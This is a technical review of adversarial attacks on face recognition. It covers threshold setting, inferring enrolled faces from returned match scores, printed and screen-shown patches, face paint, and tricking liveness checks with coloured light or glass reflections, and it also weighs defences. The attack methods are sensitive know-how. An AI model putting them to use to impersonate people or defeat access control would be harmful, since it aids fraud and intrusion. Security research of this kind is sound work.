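To set a threshold, a developer scores many pairs of pictures of different people and picks the score reached by only a permitted share of the pairs (the false match rate). The lower the rate, the more pairs this takes. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) wanted thresholds for four open-source networks at a rate of one in a million, but benchmarks such as LFW have too few pairs to measure it. They drew 4,096 people from a larger dataset, took one picture of each and compared everyone with everyone else, which makes about 8.4 million pairs. Only about eight of these may score above the threshold. Because so few pairs determine the result, they repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the thresholds. The averages were between 0.52 and 0.55 in cosine similarity, or angles of roughly 56 to 59 degrees.

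NIST now calls its evaluation of vendors' algorithms the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). The table shows the false match rates at which NIST compares the algorithms, and the share of genuine pairs they miss. The figures come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, the vendor Neurotechnology's summary of the results as of October 2026, and cover one algorithm from each of 451 developers.

| Pictures compared | False match rate | Lowest miss rate | Median miss rate |
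|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

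Neurotechnology has its own algorithm in the evaluation, but the trade publication Biometric Update also gives one in a million as the default rate.

Zhou and colleagues and Rosberg and colleagues measured their attacks at a false match rate of 0.1%, which lets through a thousand times as many strangers as a rate of one in a million. A stricter rate requires a higher similarity for a match, so an impersonator has to move the embedding further and a dodger less far. At one in a million, the impersonation rates in those studies would probably be lower and the dodging rates higher. The last row of the table shows that a median algorithm at a kiosk misses 13% of genuine pairs even without an attack, and a dodging test that doesn't exclude those misses would count them as successful attacks.

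A threshold that gives the right false match rate on average can give very different rates across groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that such false matches occur even with excellent pictures, because an algorithm gives some groups higher scores than others, for example if its training data contained too few of them. *Face Recognition*, a talk by NIST researcher Grother (2026), shows results for one algorithm with its threshold set for a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. If strangers in a group already score closer to the threshold, an impersonator within that group should need a smaller perturbation, though the talk does not test attacks.

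The false match rate also depends on the front end, so a threshold set for one front end may give a different rate with another.

### Why a score of 99 is not a 99% chance

Each vendor chooses its own scale for similarity scores. Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, using algorithms from several vendors. An algorithm from 2024 gave a score of 6,803.72, and one from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on either scale. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118 but counted as a failed match because one in 500 pairs of different people scores that high on its scale.

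AWS does not publish the formula for Rekognition's 0–100 score. The score is not a cosine multiplied by 100, since cosines can be negative. It is easy to mistake for a probability because AWS, in its *SearchFaces* documentation, calls it a similarity in one place and a confidence in another, and writes the default threshold as "80%".

A score computed from two pictures alone cannot be the probability that they show the same person, because that probability also depends on who is likely to be in front of the camera. Suppose a system matches 99% of enrolled people correctly and wrongly matches 1% of strangers. At an office door where 95% of visitors are enrolled, more than 99.9% of its matches are correct. On a street where one passer-by in 1,000 is enrolled, only about 9% are correct. An attacker makes such calculations even less reliable, because they assume that strangers show their ordinary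 faces.

### How the size of the gallery matters

A search gives a stranger many chances of a false match. If each comparison has a false match rate *f* and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *N* records is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

When *f* is one in a million, a search of 10,000 records returns a false match about 1% of the time, and a search of a million records does so about 63% of the time. In a gallery of 12 million mugshots, a size that NIST uses, a false match is practically certain.

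Large searches therefore need much stricter thresholds. The usual measure of false matches in these searches is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for unenrolled people that return a match. According to a 2024 report in Biometric Update, NIST's search test compares algorithms at a rate of 0.3%. For 1.6 million records, the formula requires a false match rate of about one in 530 million per comparison.

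The comparisons are not fully independent, because they all use the same probe. Grother shows that a face picture of only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a picture of someone else, and that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera. An impostor might therefore raise the chance of a false match just by submitting a bad picture. Galleries also contain relatives and people of similar age and origin. In one of Grother's search results, a threshold set for a false positive identification rate of 0.2% gave a rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

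NIST also warns that the formula applies only to algorithms that compare the probe with each of the *N* records separately and then sort the scores, and not all algorithms do this. One alternative is an approximate search index, which groups similar embeddings in advance and compares the probe only with the nearest groups. A perturbation might help a dodger by sending the search to the wrong group, so that the system never compares the probe with the right record, even though the score would have been above the threshold. This is an inference from how such indexes work, without a measured success rate to support it.

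A larger gallery helps an impostor who doesn't need to match a particular person. In the search of a million records, someone who isn't enrolled already matches somebody 63% of the time with an unaltered image, so an attack with a 70% success rate would add only 7 percentage points. A perturbation also doesn't need to raise the similarity score as much, because the most similar of a million enrolled people probably already scores close to the threshold.

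An impostor who wants one particular person's account gains nothing from the other 999,999 records. Without an attack, the chance of matching that person is still one in a million, and the perturbation has to move the embedding to a single vector. The other records may even make the attack harder, because if the system returns only the best match, the victim's record has to score higher than everyone else's, including the impostor's own if they are enrolled. An operator who raises the threshold because the gallery is large makes this kind of impersonation harder but dodging easier.

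### Several photographs of one person

A system with several photographs of each person needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a person has three enrolled photographs, the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.40, and a dodging attack has lowered the scores to 0.36, 0.41 and 0.30.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best of the three scores | 0.41 | Match |
| Average the three scores | 0.357 | No match |
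| Average the three embeddings, rescale to length 1, then compare | 0.417 | Match |

The attack fails under the best-match rule, because one matching photograph out of three is enough to identify the person, but the same perturbation succeeds if the system averages the scores.

The last row is based on an assumed similarity of 0.6 between each pair of enrolled photographs. Their average embedding then has a length of 0.856, and rescaling it to length 1 divides the average score by that number. The more the photographs differ, the shorter the average vector and the larger the increase in the score. Here, averaging embeddings leads to the opposite decision from averaging scores.

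The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it uses one threshold for all three rules. Taking the best of three scores also gives a stranger three chances to match, which can make false matches up to three times as common. To keep the same false match rate, a developer has to raise the threshold for that rule, and in this example raising it by 0.02 would be enough for the dodger to avoid a match. For a similar reason, Kim and colleagues chose not to take their thresholds from the IJB-C benchmark, whose records are averages over several pictures, while theirs came from single pictures.

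The best-match rule helps an impersonator, because the altered picture needs to resemble only one of the victim's photographs. Enrolling more photographs therefore makes dodging harder and impersonation easier, unless the operator adjusts the threshold.

### Candidate lists and human review

NIST recommends non-zero thresholds for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft or controlling access, where false positives must be rare and people seldom intervene. When police investigate a crime, the system may instead apply no threshold and return a fixed number of candidates, ranked by score, for someone to review. It returns them even if the person in the probe is not in the gallery, so every such search produces false candidates.

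To evade a list like this, a dodger has to make their own record rank below enough strangers' records. If a share *f* of strangers score above a given value, about *N* · *f* records in a gallery of *N* do. Suppose the reviewer sees eight candidates. With 10,000 records, the dodger's similarity to their own record has to fall to a level that one stranger in 1,250 reaches. With a million records, it only has to fall to a level that one stranger in 125,000 reaches. The dodger therefore has to move the embedding further when the gallery is small, and in both cases further than they would to get below a threshold that one stranger in a million reaches.

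NIST (2019) found that, for at least 5% of images, algorithms often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones. A dodging attack that partly succeeds has the same result. An automatic system returns nothing, but a reviewer still sees the right face at the top of the list. An operator can also lower the threshold after an empty search. In Grother's illustration of Clearview AI's system, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nobody, and a second search at 42 returns two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

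A human reviewer can also make impersonation harder, because a slightly perturbed picture of the impostor still looks like the impostor, but how much harder is uncertain. According to Grother, algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or in a hurry. People may do better at ruling out a match, for example by spotting a small feature that appears in only one of the pictures. He also cites the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, which followed face searches that involved no adversarial attack.

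### Changing the record instead of the probe

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so changing the stored embedding can lower the match score as effectively as changing the probe embedding. LowKey, a 2021 tool, uses this symmetry by altering photographs before a company scrapes and enrols them.

LowKey alters a photograph before the later probe is available. It moves the altered photograph's embedding away from the clean photograph's, on the assumption that future pictures of the same person will have embeddings near the clean one. How well this works depends on the angle *a* between the altered and clean embeddings and the angle *b* between the clean embedding and the new probe's. The similarity between the probe and the altered record is at most cos(*a* − *b*), and is about cos *a* · cos *b* if the two displacements are unrelated.

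In Croft and colleagues' tests, photographs altered by LowKey had a similarity of −0.58 to the clean originals when the front end was the one used in optimisation. If a new probe has a similarity of 0.70 to the clean photograph, its similarity to the altered record is about −0.41, and at most 0.18, so a threshold of 0.40 rejects it. With dlib as the detector, the similarity between altered and clean photographs was 0.56. The same probe would then score about 0.39 against the altered record, just below the threshold, and could in principle score as high as 0.98.

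As with Fawkes, a single clean photograph can undo the protection, but only under some matching rules. If the probe scores 0.05 and 0.10 against two altered photographs and 0.70 against a clean one, the best-match rule identifies the user, but a rule that averages the scores gives 0.28 and does not. The user also has to commit to a perturbation years in advance, because she can't update photographs that a company has already copied. If the company keeps them, it can compute new embeddings with a newer network.

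### Working out a face from returned scores

Every score that a system returns gives an attacker information about the stored embedding. Kaznacheev and colleagues used about 10,000 scores to design their forehead patch. Kim and colleagues used far fewer for impersonation. They inferred the victim's embedding from the scores and generated a new face to match it. The attacker needs no picture of the victim, and no perturbation budget applies because there is no original picture to stay close to.

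An attacker can use match scores to locate an enrolled embedding, much as one can find a place on a globe from its distances to known cities. Each score indicates the angle between the enrolled embedding and the embedding of one of the attacker's pictures. With enough scores, the attacker can narrow the enrolled embedding's position to a small region. The attacker can't see the target network's embeddings, but well-trained networks arrange faces in much the same way, so the attacker can estimate the position in a surrogate network's space. A second network then turns the estimated embedding into a picture of a face.

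A hundred scores can't determine an embedding with several hundred dimensions exactly. Differences between the two networks add error, and so does the network that generates the face. Kim and colleagues studied these errors in a similar attack from a 2024 paper that one of them had co-written. Its faces averaged a cosine similarity of 0.33 to the target, below the 0.52 needed at a false match rate of one in a million. Removing the mismatch between networks raised the average to 0.46, and perfect face generation would have raised it to 0.53. Also choosing better query pictures would have raised it to 0.64. The old attack thus failed at strict thresholds because several moderate errors added up, and the new one reduces each of them.

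The table shows how often the generated face matched the enrolled one in Amazon's service, with 100 queries per victim. The researchers reran the 2024 attack themselves for the comparison. AWS sets the threshold to 80 by default and, according to Kim and colleagues, recommends at least 99 for law enforcement.

| Benchmark and attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
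| LFW, 2024 attack | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| LFW, new attack | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| CFP-FP, 2024 attack | 14.9% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| CFP-FP, new attack | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.2% |
| AgeDB, 2024 attack | 15.5% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| AgeDB, new attack | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |

These success rates are very high for a black-box attack at a threshold meant for serious decisions. Some of the generated faces scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the victim, so the threshold offered little protection. The faces did not look much like the victims, however, and a human reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing.

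The attack was less consistent against open-source networks at a false match rate of one in a million. It succeeded between 32.6% and 89.3% of the time against three networks that the attacker did not have. It succeeded least often against the network that differed most from the surrogate in design and training.

The count of 100 excludes preparatory queries, which do not involve the victim and which the attacker can reuse for later victims. The researchers did not attack any real deployment, and they submitted the faces as files, so the pictures did not have to pass a camera or a liveness check. Above all, the attacker must be able to compare chosen pictures with the victim's record and read the scores. AWS customers can do this with their own galleries, but someone at a customer's door normally sees only whether it opens.

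### Hiding scores and limiting queries

The simplest defense is to return only the match decision, without the score. If the system's false match rate is one in a million, an attacker who submits strangers' faces will almost always get "no" whatever the enrolled embedding is, and so learns almost nothing. Kim and colleagues object that hiding scores is not a fundamental fix, because insiders such as the service's developers can still read the raw responses. The objection is fair, but outsiders cannot carry out this attack without the scores, and an operator can also restrict which staff see them.

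Rounding the scores is a weaker version of the same defence. A sample response in AWS's *Searching for a face with a face ID* gives a similarity of 84.6859. A scale from 0 to 100 with four decimals has about a million possible values, and rounding to whole numbers would leave 101. Most of the lost detail would be in the scores the attack relies on, those between the victim and unrelated faces. Kim and colleagues' estimate of Amazon's scale gives a score below 1 to two faces whose embeddings are at right angles, so rounding would turn many of the useful scores into zeros. This suggests that rounding could work well, but only an experiment can show how well, and an attacker might compensate with more queries or with faces that score higher.

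By default, an AWS face search returns only faces that score above 80, so searching with a typical stranger's picture returns no scores. A customer who lowers this threshold to zero can receive scores for up to 4,096 faces at once. If an application passes those scores on to its users, they have the information needed for the attack.

A limit on queries has to be low to stop the attack. At a threshold of 99, the attack's success rate stayed low for small query budgets and rose sharply after about 50 queries. At thresholds of 80 and 90, it was close to 100% with 60 queries. A cap of ten failed attempts per account would therefore stop the attack in this form. The throughput limits in AWS's documentation restrict how fast a customer can send requests, not how many pictures someone can compare with one record.

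Caps on failed attempts suit verification better than identification. A banking app can lock an account after several failures. An office door system compares every arrival with every record, so 1,000 employees who each enter twice a day produce 2,000 comparisons per record daily. Nearly all of these fail simply because the record belongs to another employee. Capping them would lock employees out, so the operator has to withhold the match scores instead.

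Query limits were more effective against older attacks, which needed thousands of scores. Many of those attacks also improved a picture step by step, producing a series of similar queries that a service can detect. Kim and colleagues' queries do not depend on earlier answers, so they do not form such a series. But if an attacker reused the same pictures against many victims, a service could look for them.

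The last option is to change the embedding network so that its arrangement of faces is harder to predict from public networks. Kim and colleagues tested two training methods on networks of the same basic design. The attack succeeded 84.9% and 89.3% of the time against two ordinary networks, but 41.3% of the time against a network trained to spread embeddings more evenly and 0.13% against one trained to keep accuracy high under stricter thresholds. However, the attacker used the same surrogate throughout. If a network trained by the second method became public, an attacker could use it as the surrogate, and much of the mismatch that protected the system might disappear.

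## Perturbations that must pass a camera and a liveness check

An attack that works when submitted as an image file, like Kim and colleagues' generated faces, may fail at an office door, where a camera has to photograph the face and a liveness check may examine it before matching.

### Three routes into the system

An attacker can alter a picture file, alter the scene in front of the camera, or replace the camera's video with a false stream.

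An attacker can use an altered file if the system accepts uploads. The attacker sets every pixel value exactly, and those values stay the same until the front end resamples the picture. The file has to pass face detection, any quality filter and matching. Any liveness check has only one still picture to examine.

The attacker alters the scene by wearing, painting on, holding up or projecting something. The camera changes how this looks, and the resulting image must still pass the same checks as a digital file. The attack must also get past the liveness check and any guard who is watching. The ISO/IEC 30107 standard covers this kind of attack, and Part 3 describes how to test for it.

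In an injection attack, also called a false stream, the recognition software receives video that its camera did not record. The perturbation doesn't have to survive printing or photography, and the video can show a moving, blinking face. A liveness check that looks for paper or a screen may find neither, so the system needs a separate check that the video came from its own camera. Tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3 do not cover injection, because nobody presents anything to the camera. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection, and a good result under one document doesn't predict a good result under the other.

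Many experiments described as physical combine the first two routes. Researchers photograph someone wearing the perturbation, then submit the photograph as a file to a network or an online service. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites 26 studies that worked this way and only 4 that tested complete products, such as a phone's face unlock. The 26 studies include the camera's effects but don't test any liveness check built into a product.

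### What the camera does to a perturbation

Wang and colleagues write a picture with a patch as

*x*′ = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *p*

where *p* is the patch and the mask *M* is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. On a computer, this places the attacker's exact values in the picture. In a physical attack, the values that reach the network differ from the ones the attacker computed.

Printing a perturbation changes its colours, because a printer reproduces fewer colours than a screen can show. The camera then changes them again. Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019) used grey patches for this reason in *On adversarial patches*. Grey may also help when nothing is printed. In digital tests of a forehead patch by Kaznacheev and colleagues, the grey version fooled ArcFace 80.7% of the time and a coloured version 70.1%.

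The patch then bends with the skin, turns with the head and shrinks in the picture as the wearer moves away. Light and shadow change its brightness. In *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) write that the lens distorts the picture, the sensor adds noise, and the camera's software fills in missing colour values, corrects the white balance and compresses the result. They report that patches optimised without accounting for these steps lose much of their effect.

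In Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests, moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel ruined most MI-FGSM perturbations. A person walking towards a camera shifts these positions by more than that almost continuously. Fine noise over the whole face is therefore unlikely to work in the physical world, so attackers mostly use patches.

### Optimising over many conditions

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced for physical objects in general. In each round, the attacker simulates many conditions, such as different head angles, distances and brightness levels, and changes the patch to improve the average result. For dodging, the full objective is typically

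minimise over *p*: E[ cos( *F*(*A*(*t*(*x*, *p*))), *g* ) ] + λ · TV(*p*) + κ · NPS(*p*)

Here *t* applies the patch to the photograph *x* under one randomly chosen condition. As before, *A* is the alignment step, *F* is the embedding network and *g* is the wearer's record. E is the average over photographs and conditions. For impersonation, *g* is the victim's record and the cosine term changes sign. Pautov and colleagues use the same approach, although their published formulas have the two signs the wrong way round.

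The other two terms make the patch easier to reproduce, and λ and κ set their weights. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(*p*) = Σ √( (*p*ᵢ,ⱼ − *p*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + (*p*ᵢ,ⱼ − *p*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² )

A plain patch scores 0, while a chessboard of single black and white pixels scores about 1.41 per pixel if values run from 0 to 1. The non-printability score measures how far each pixel is from the nearest colour in a set *C* that the printer can reproduce. A common form is

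NPS(*p*) = Σ min over *c* in *C* of ‖*p*ᵢ,ⱼ − *c*‖

Suppose one patch lowers the wearer's similarity to her own record to 0.05 when she faces the camera but only to 0.65 when she turns her head. Another patch lowers it to 0.30 in both poses. An attack optimised only on frontal pictures would produce the first patch. EOT would produce the second, because the similarity averaged over the two poses is 0.30 with the second patch and 0.35 with the first. The second patch also keeps the similarity below a threshold of 0.40 in both poses.

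A patch can also have a low average and still fail in one pose. If the first patch gave 0.50 in the turned pose, its average would be 0.275, and EOT would select it even though the system would still recognise the wearer whenever she turned her head. EOT doesn't optimise the patch for conditions that the attacker failed to simulate.

### Spectacle frames and printed patches

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues printed optimised patterns on spectacle frames, work that Wei and colleagues describe as the foundation of physical attacks on face recognition. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, cite success rates for the frames of up to 97% for dodging and 75% for impersonation. Pautov and colleagues note, however, that the frames were designed for one wearer with his head in a fixed position. In Claudel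 and colleagues' own digital comparison, the spectacle method succeeded at impersonation only 9.1% of the time.

Claudel and colleagues use a generator that produces a patch for any pair of attacker and victim without new training. They tested the patches only digitally, by pasting them onto pictures from existing datasets, and left physical trials to future work. Their impersonation rate of about 27% against FaceNet is therefore not evidence that anyone could wear such a patch successfully.

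One of their results does matter for physical use, although it comes from pictures of whole pedestrians. The attack was much less effective when the patch was made to look natural. An unfamiliar network's mean average precision, which measures how well it ranked pictures of the right person, was 72% without a patch, 0.4% with an unrestricted patch and 43% with a natural-looking one.

Pautov and colleagues had full access to an ArcFace network, and two of them wore printed patches to attack it. They measured how the patch would bend on the wearer and included that distortion in the optimisation. The table shows the average cosine similarities for their spectacle frames.

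| Picture | Similarity to the wearer | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.65 to 0.70 | Below 0.30 |
| Patch added digitally, photographs used in optimisation | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Patch added digitally, new photographs | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Patch printed and worn | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Printing and wearing the frames lowered the similarity to the target by 0.09, but moving to new photographs had already lowered it by 0.20. Much of the apparent physical loss may therefore be overfitting, since the team optimised the frames on only 14 photographs. They used 5 photographs for the physical test.

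Pautov and colleagues count the attack as a success because the worn frames brought the picture closer to the target than to the wearer. That would be enough in a system that always returns the nearest person. The picture would match neither person at the thresholds of 0.52 to 0.55 that Kim and colleagues measured for a false match rate of one in a million, so the wearer would have dodged recognition but failed to impersonate anyone. A forehead patch gave similar figures, 0.32 and 0.39, on three test photographs. A sticker on the nose did not work once printed.

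In a larger physical test in 2025, Kaznacheev and colleagues had ten people wear a printed forehead patch and walk towards a camera for 60 seconds, indoors and outdoors, moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. The researchers added ten reference pictures of each person to a public face dataset and counted the video frames in which the system identified the wearer as someone else.

ArcFace, the network used to design the patch, got 63% to 72% of frames wrong, and FaceNet got 92% to 99% wrong. This is good evidence that a printed patch can transfer to another network, but anything on the forehead fools FaceNet easily. In the digital test, a piece of a stranger's forehead fooled FaceNet 68.2% of the time and ArcFace only 5.7% of the time. The physical results do not include this control.

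As with patches against detectors, the frames in which the attack failed matter more to someone avoiding surveillance. Ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second would contain roughly 70 to 90 frames in which ArcFace still ranked the wearer's own record first.

### A phone screen and face paint

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed patches on a phone instead of printing them. Five volunteers held the phone in front of part of their face. The researchers optimised the patches on ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, and tested them on a commercial face recognition camera whose model they did not know. Each volunteer tried five patches five times, giving 125 trials for each method.

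The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 56% of trials with smooth patches and 48% with patches optimised without the total variation term. Three earlier types of patch, shown on the same screen, succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials. The smooth patches also did better than those optimised without the term against both other systems tested, although the team had argued that smoothness matters less on a screen. Perhaps smoothness helps a patch transfer whether or not it is printed.

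This study is unusual because it tested a complete commercial product, but the attack has limited use, since at a door it only keeps an authorised employee out. The researchers say the camera still detected the person correctly with a blank or random screen, but they give no success rate for those tests. They also did not test the manufacturer's own defences.

*Adversarial Camouflage* reports a larger test, with face paint. To get one pattern that anybody could copy, the researchers optimised a few numbers for the width, angle and colour of stripes and chevrons instead of individual pixels. Small copying errors then make little difference. In most simulations, slight changes to the pattern altered recognition accuracy by less than one percentage point.

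The patterns were tested first on pictures in which an image generator had painted the face, then on 20 volunteers. The volunteers posed in five head positions at two distances, giving 1,120 photographs. The table shows ten networks' average accuracy at recognising that two pictures showed the same person.

| Pattern | Generated pictures | Painted volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.5% |
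| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best optimised pattern | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The pattern that nearly defeated recognition on computer-generated pictures left four out of five comparisons correct on real faces. The photographs probably explain some of this gap. The generated pictures started from everyday photographs of celebrities, while the volunteers' portraits were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day, which makes them much easier to match.

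The results also varied widely around the average, depending on the network. With the best pattern, accuracy fell to 48.7% for one version of FaceNet but only to 97.2% for a small modern network called IResNet18. Accuracy was still 90.7% for TransFace, the network used to optimise the pattern. Several volunteers said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. The researchers suggest that Apple's threshold is stricter than theirs. This is plausible, but they do not report how many volunteers had this problem, and it is impossible to tell from a locked phone which check failed.

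### How presentation attack detection works

Kong, Wang and Li (2023), in *Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, review the signals that presentation attack detection can use to tell a live face from a fake:

- **Texture:** paper and screens leave fine patterns that skin doesn't have.
- **Depth:** a print is flat. Some networks learn to estimate a depth map from an ordinary picture, using training examples in which every fake face has no depth.
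- **Pulse and movement:** skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and a live person blinks and can turn their head on request.
- **Other sensors:** paper, silicone and skin look different in infrared and thermal images, and they reflect sound and radio waves differently. A system called Echoface achieved more than 96% accuracy with sound alone.

A network can overfit to the fakes in its training data, so developers add some of these signals to make it more reliable on unfamiliar fakes. A serial system runs the liveness check first and rejects a suspected fake without matching it. A parallel system runs both the check and the matching, then combines the results.

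ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) as the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) as the share of genuine presentations that it rejects. Neither rate involves matching, so a detector can have a high APCER even if the face matcher stops every attack. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostor attacks that get through the whole system.

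### A patch on a live face

A print or mask of the victim already has the right face, so matching it is easy and the liveness check is the main obstacle. For an impostor wearing a patch, the main obstacle is matching. The impostor's face has depth and a pulse, blinks, and turns when asked. Only the patch is artificial, and it has to make an embedding network match the rest of the impostor's face to the victim's.

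A detector that averages its evidence over the whole face could easily accept such a person as live, because most of the face is live. Kong and colleagues say that glasses and make-up that partly hide a face are harder to detect than full prints and masks. A depth or pulse check might detect a patch if it examined each part of the face separately, but it would also have to accept ordinary spectacles, plasters and make-up.

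*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists adversarial glasses alongside masks as presentation attack instruments, so the standard's vocabulary covers them. But a laboratory reports APCER only for the kinds of instrument it tested, so a low APCER for prints and masks does not show how well the system detects adversarial patches.

In the patch studies, Pautov and colleagues, Kaznacheev and colleagues and the face-paint researchers all passed their photographs or videos to embedding networks without a liveness check. There is better evidence that wearable masks can pass such a check. According to *Adversarial Camouflage*, AT3D's 3D-printed pieces can get past both recognition and anti-spoofing systems but must be fitted precisely. ProjAttacker (2025) instead projects a pattern onto the face, which requires a projector and controlled lighting.

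### Coloured light and reflections

In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attacked the liveness check with AdvColor, which shines coloured light on a printed photograph of the victim. The print supplies the identity, so the colour only has to make the print pass as a live face without spoiling its quality. They searched for suitable colours using only the liveness detector's accept-or-reject decisions, and used EOT to simulate glare and changes in brightness and viewing angle.

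The researchers built a system with an anti-spoofing network (CDCN++), a quality check and a matcher. No live people took part. The anti-spoofing network accepted 7% of the prints in ordinary light. In the best physical arrangement with coloured light, it accepted 96%, and the researchers report an overall success rate of 88%.

They define that overall rate in two incompatible ways, first as success against the whole system and then as the share of correct matches among pictures that had already passed the first two checks. Under the second definition, at most 84% of all attempts succeeded. Either figure is high, but the result also depended on the positions of the light and camera. With one colour reused for all prints, the detector accepted 95% of them at first and 60% after the team moved the light and camera.

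Results on two commercial anti-spoofing models were much weaker. The researchers took 500 photographs under light of randomly chosen colours, and the models accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of them. An attacker who could tune the colour to those models might do better, but it isn't clear that the coloured light helped, because there is no rate for ordinary prints on the same two models. One company required the area around the face to be in the picture, which exposed the edges of the paper. The other often rejected a picture because of its lighting before it reached the anti-spoofing model.

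A purple light on a sheet of paper would not fool a guard, but Cao and colleagues argue that this hardly matters at an unattended door. Of the 40 industry workers they surveyed, 78% considered conspicuous attacks of this general kind more harmful than invisible ones. Respondents first saw examples and success rates, which may have influenced their answers.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used a reflection instead. A sheet of glass in front of the camera reflects a picture of the victim's face over the attacker's, a stage illusion from the 19th century. The camera records a mixture:

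captured picture = (1 − *R*) · attacker's face + *R* · victim's picture

where *R* is the share of light that the glass reflects. The attack needs no access to any network. The researchers report that it achieved high impersonation rates on five open-source networks and also got past three presentation attack detectors and four detectors for digitally blended faces, with varying success.

The liveness result is weak evidence that adding a reflection would fool a working detector, because the detectors tested already accepted most faces shown on a screen, one of the basic attacks they exist to stop. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used portraits of 100 people on a laptop screen in place of live attackers, and their "genuine" pictures were also photographs of that screen. The presentation attack detectors wrongly rejected fewer than 6.67% of these genuine pictures, so they accepted more than 93%.

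The researchers believe that live volunteers would not have changed their conclusions. That may be true for matching, although they set the false match rate at 1% or 5%, which is very lax for access control. For liveness, only a test with live people and a detector that reliably rejects screens could show whether they are right.

### Anti-recognition clothing

Several brands sell clothing that they say confuses recognition systems. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* describes two kinds on sale in 2026. One has patterns that can supposedly make software mistake the wearer for an animal or object. The other reflects infrared light so that the face disappears in a glare.

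The claim about animals concerns object detection, not face recognition. Software that fails to label somebody as a person may still find and match their face. A patterned jumper also lies almost entirely outside the aligned crop, so it has to disrupt face detection to work. Experiments with printed T-shirts and patches behind people's heads suggest that this is difficult while the face is uncovered.

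Infrared-reflecting clothing could plausibly work at night against a camera that lights the scene with infrared. An ordinary colour camera in daylight mostly filters out infrared, so the glare would not appear.

The Week gives no test results for any garment. It quotes a warning from the website Digital Trends that a controlled test on one object detector cannot show that a garment defeats face recognition in public, where lighting, camera position and newer software can change the result. A useful test would report how often a system finds and matches the same people's faces with the garment, without it, and with an ordinary patterned garment. The face-paint study ran this kind of test with paint, and most face comparisons were still correct even with a pattern painted directly on the face.

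Some of the designers also aim to raise awareness, which the clothing can do whether or not it works on a camera. Nicole Scheller of Urban Privacy told Euronews that such fashion can do this because it is so eye-catching, and Nick Tidball of Vollebak called it a public statement.

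## Defences and how to test them

The owner of a face recognition system can retrain the embedding network, screen out perturbed pictures, or clean every picture before matching it. The owner can also compare results across several networks or video frames, or try to prove that small changes to a picture can't alter a decision. Most of these defences somewhat reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, and many protect far less once the attacker knows about them.

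### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds perturbed faces to the training data, labelled with the correct person, so that the network learns to place them near the clean ones. If θ stands for the network's parameters and *L* for its training loss, the objective is

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ], with no pixel value changed by more than ε

where E is the average over training pictures *x* of people *y*. The inner maximisation is an attack. For each picture, PGD or a similar method looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. The two steps alternate throughout training, because each adjustment makes the earlier perturbations out of date. With ten attack steps per picture, the network needs about eleven gradient computations where ordinary training needs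 one.

According to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026), adversarial training makes networks such as ArcFace more robust but often less accurate on clean pictures, because it distorts the arrangement of embeddings. TRADES, a common variant, uses separate loss terms for clean accuracy and robustness, so the developer can choose the balance between them.

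*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean queries in place recognition systems, which, like face recognition systems, search a gallery for the nearest embedding. After three rounds of plain adversarial training, the share of clean queries with a correct top match fell by 9.5 percentage points on one network and 6.9 on another. With a method designed to limit this loss, the share fell by 2.2 and 1.4 points.

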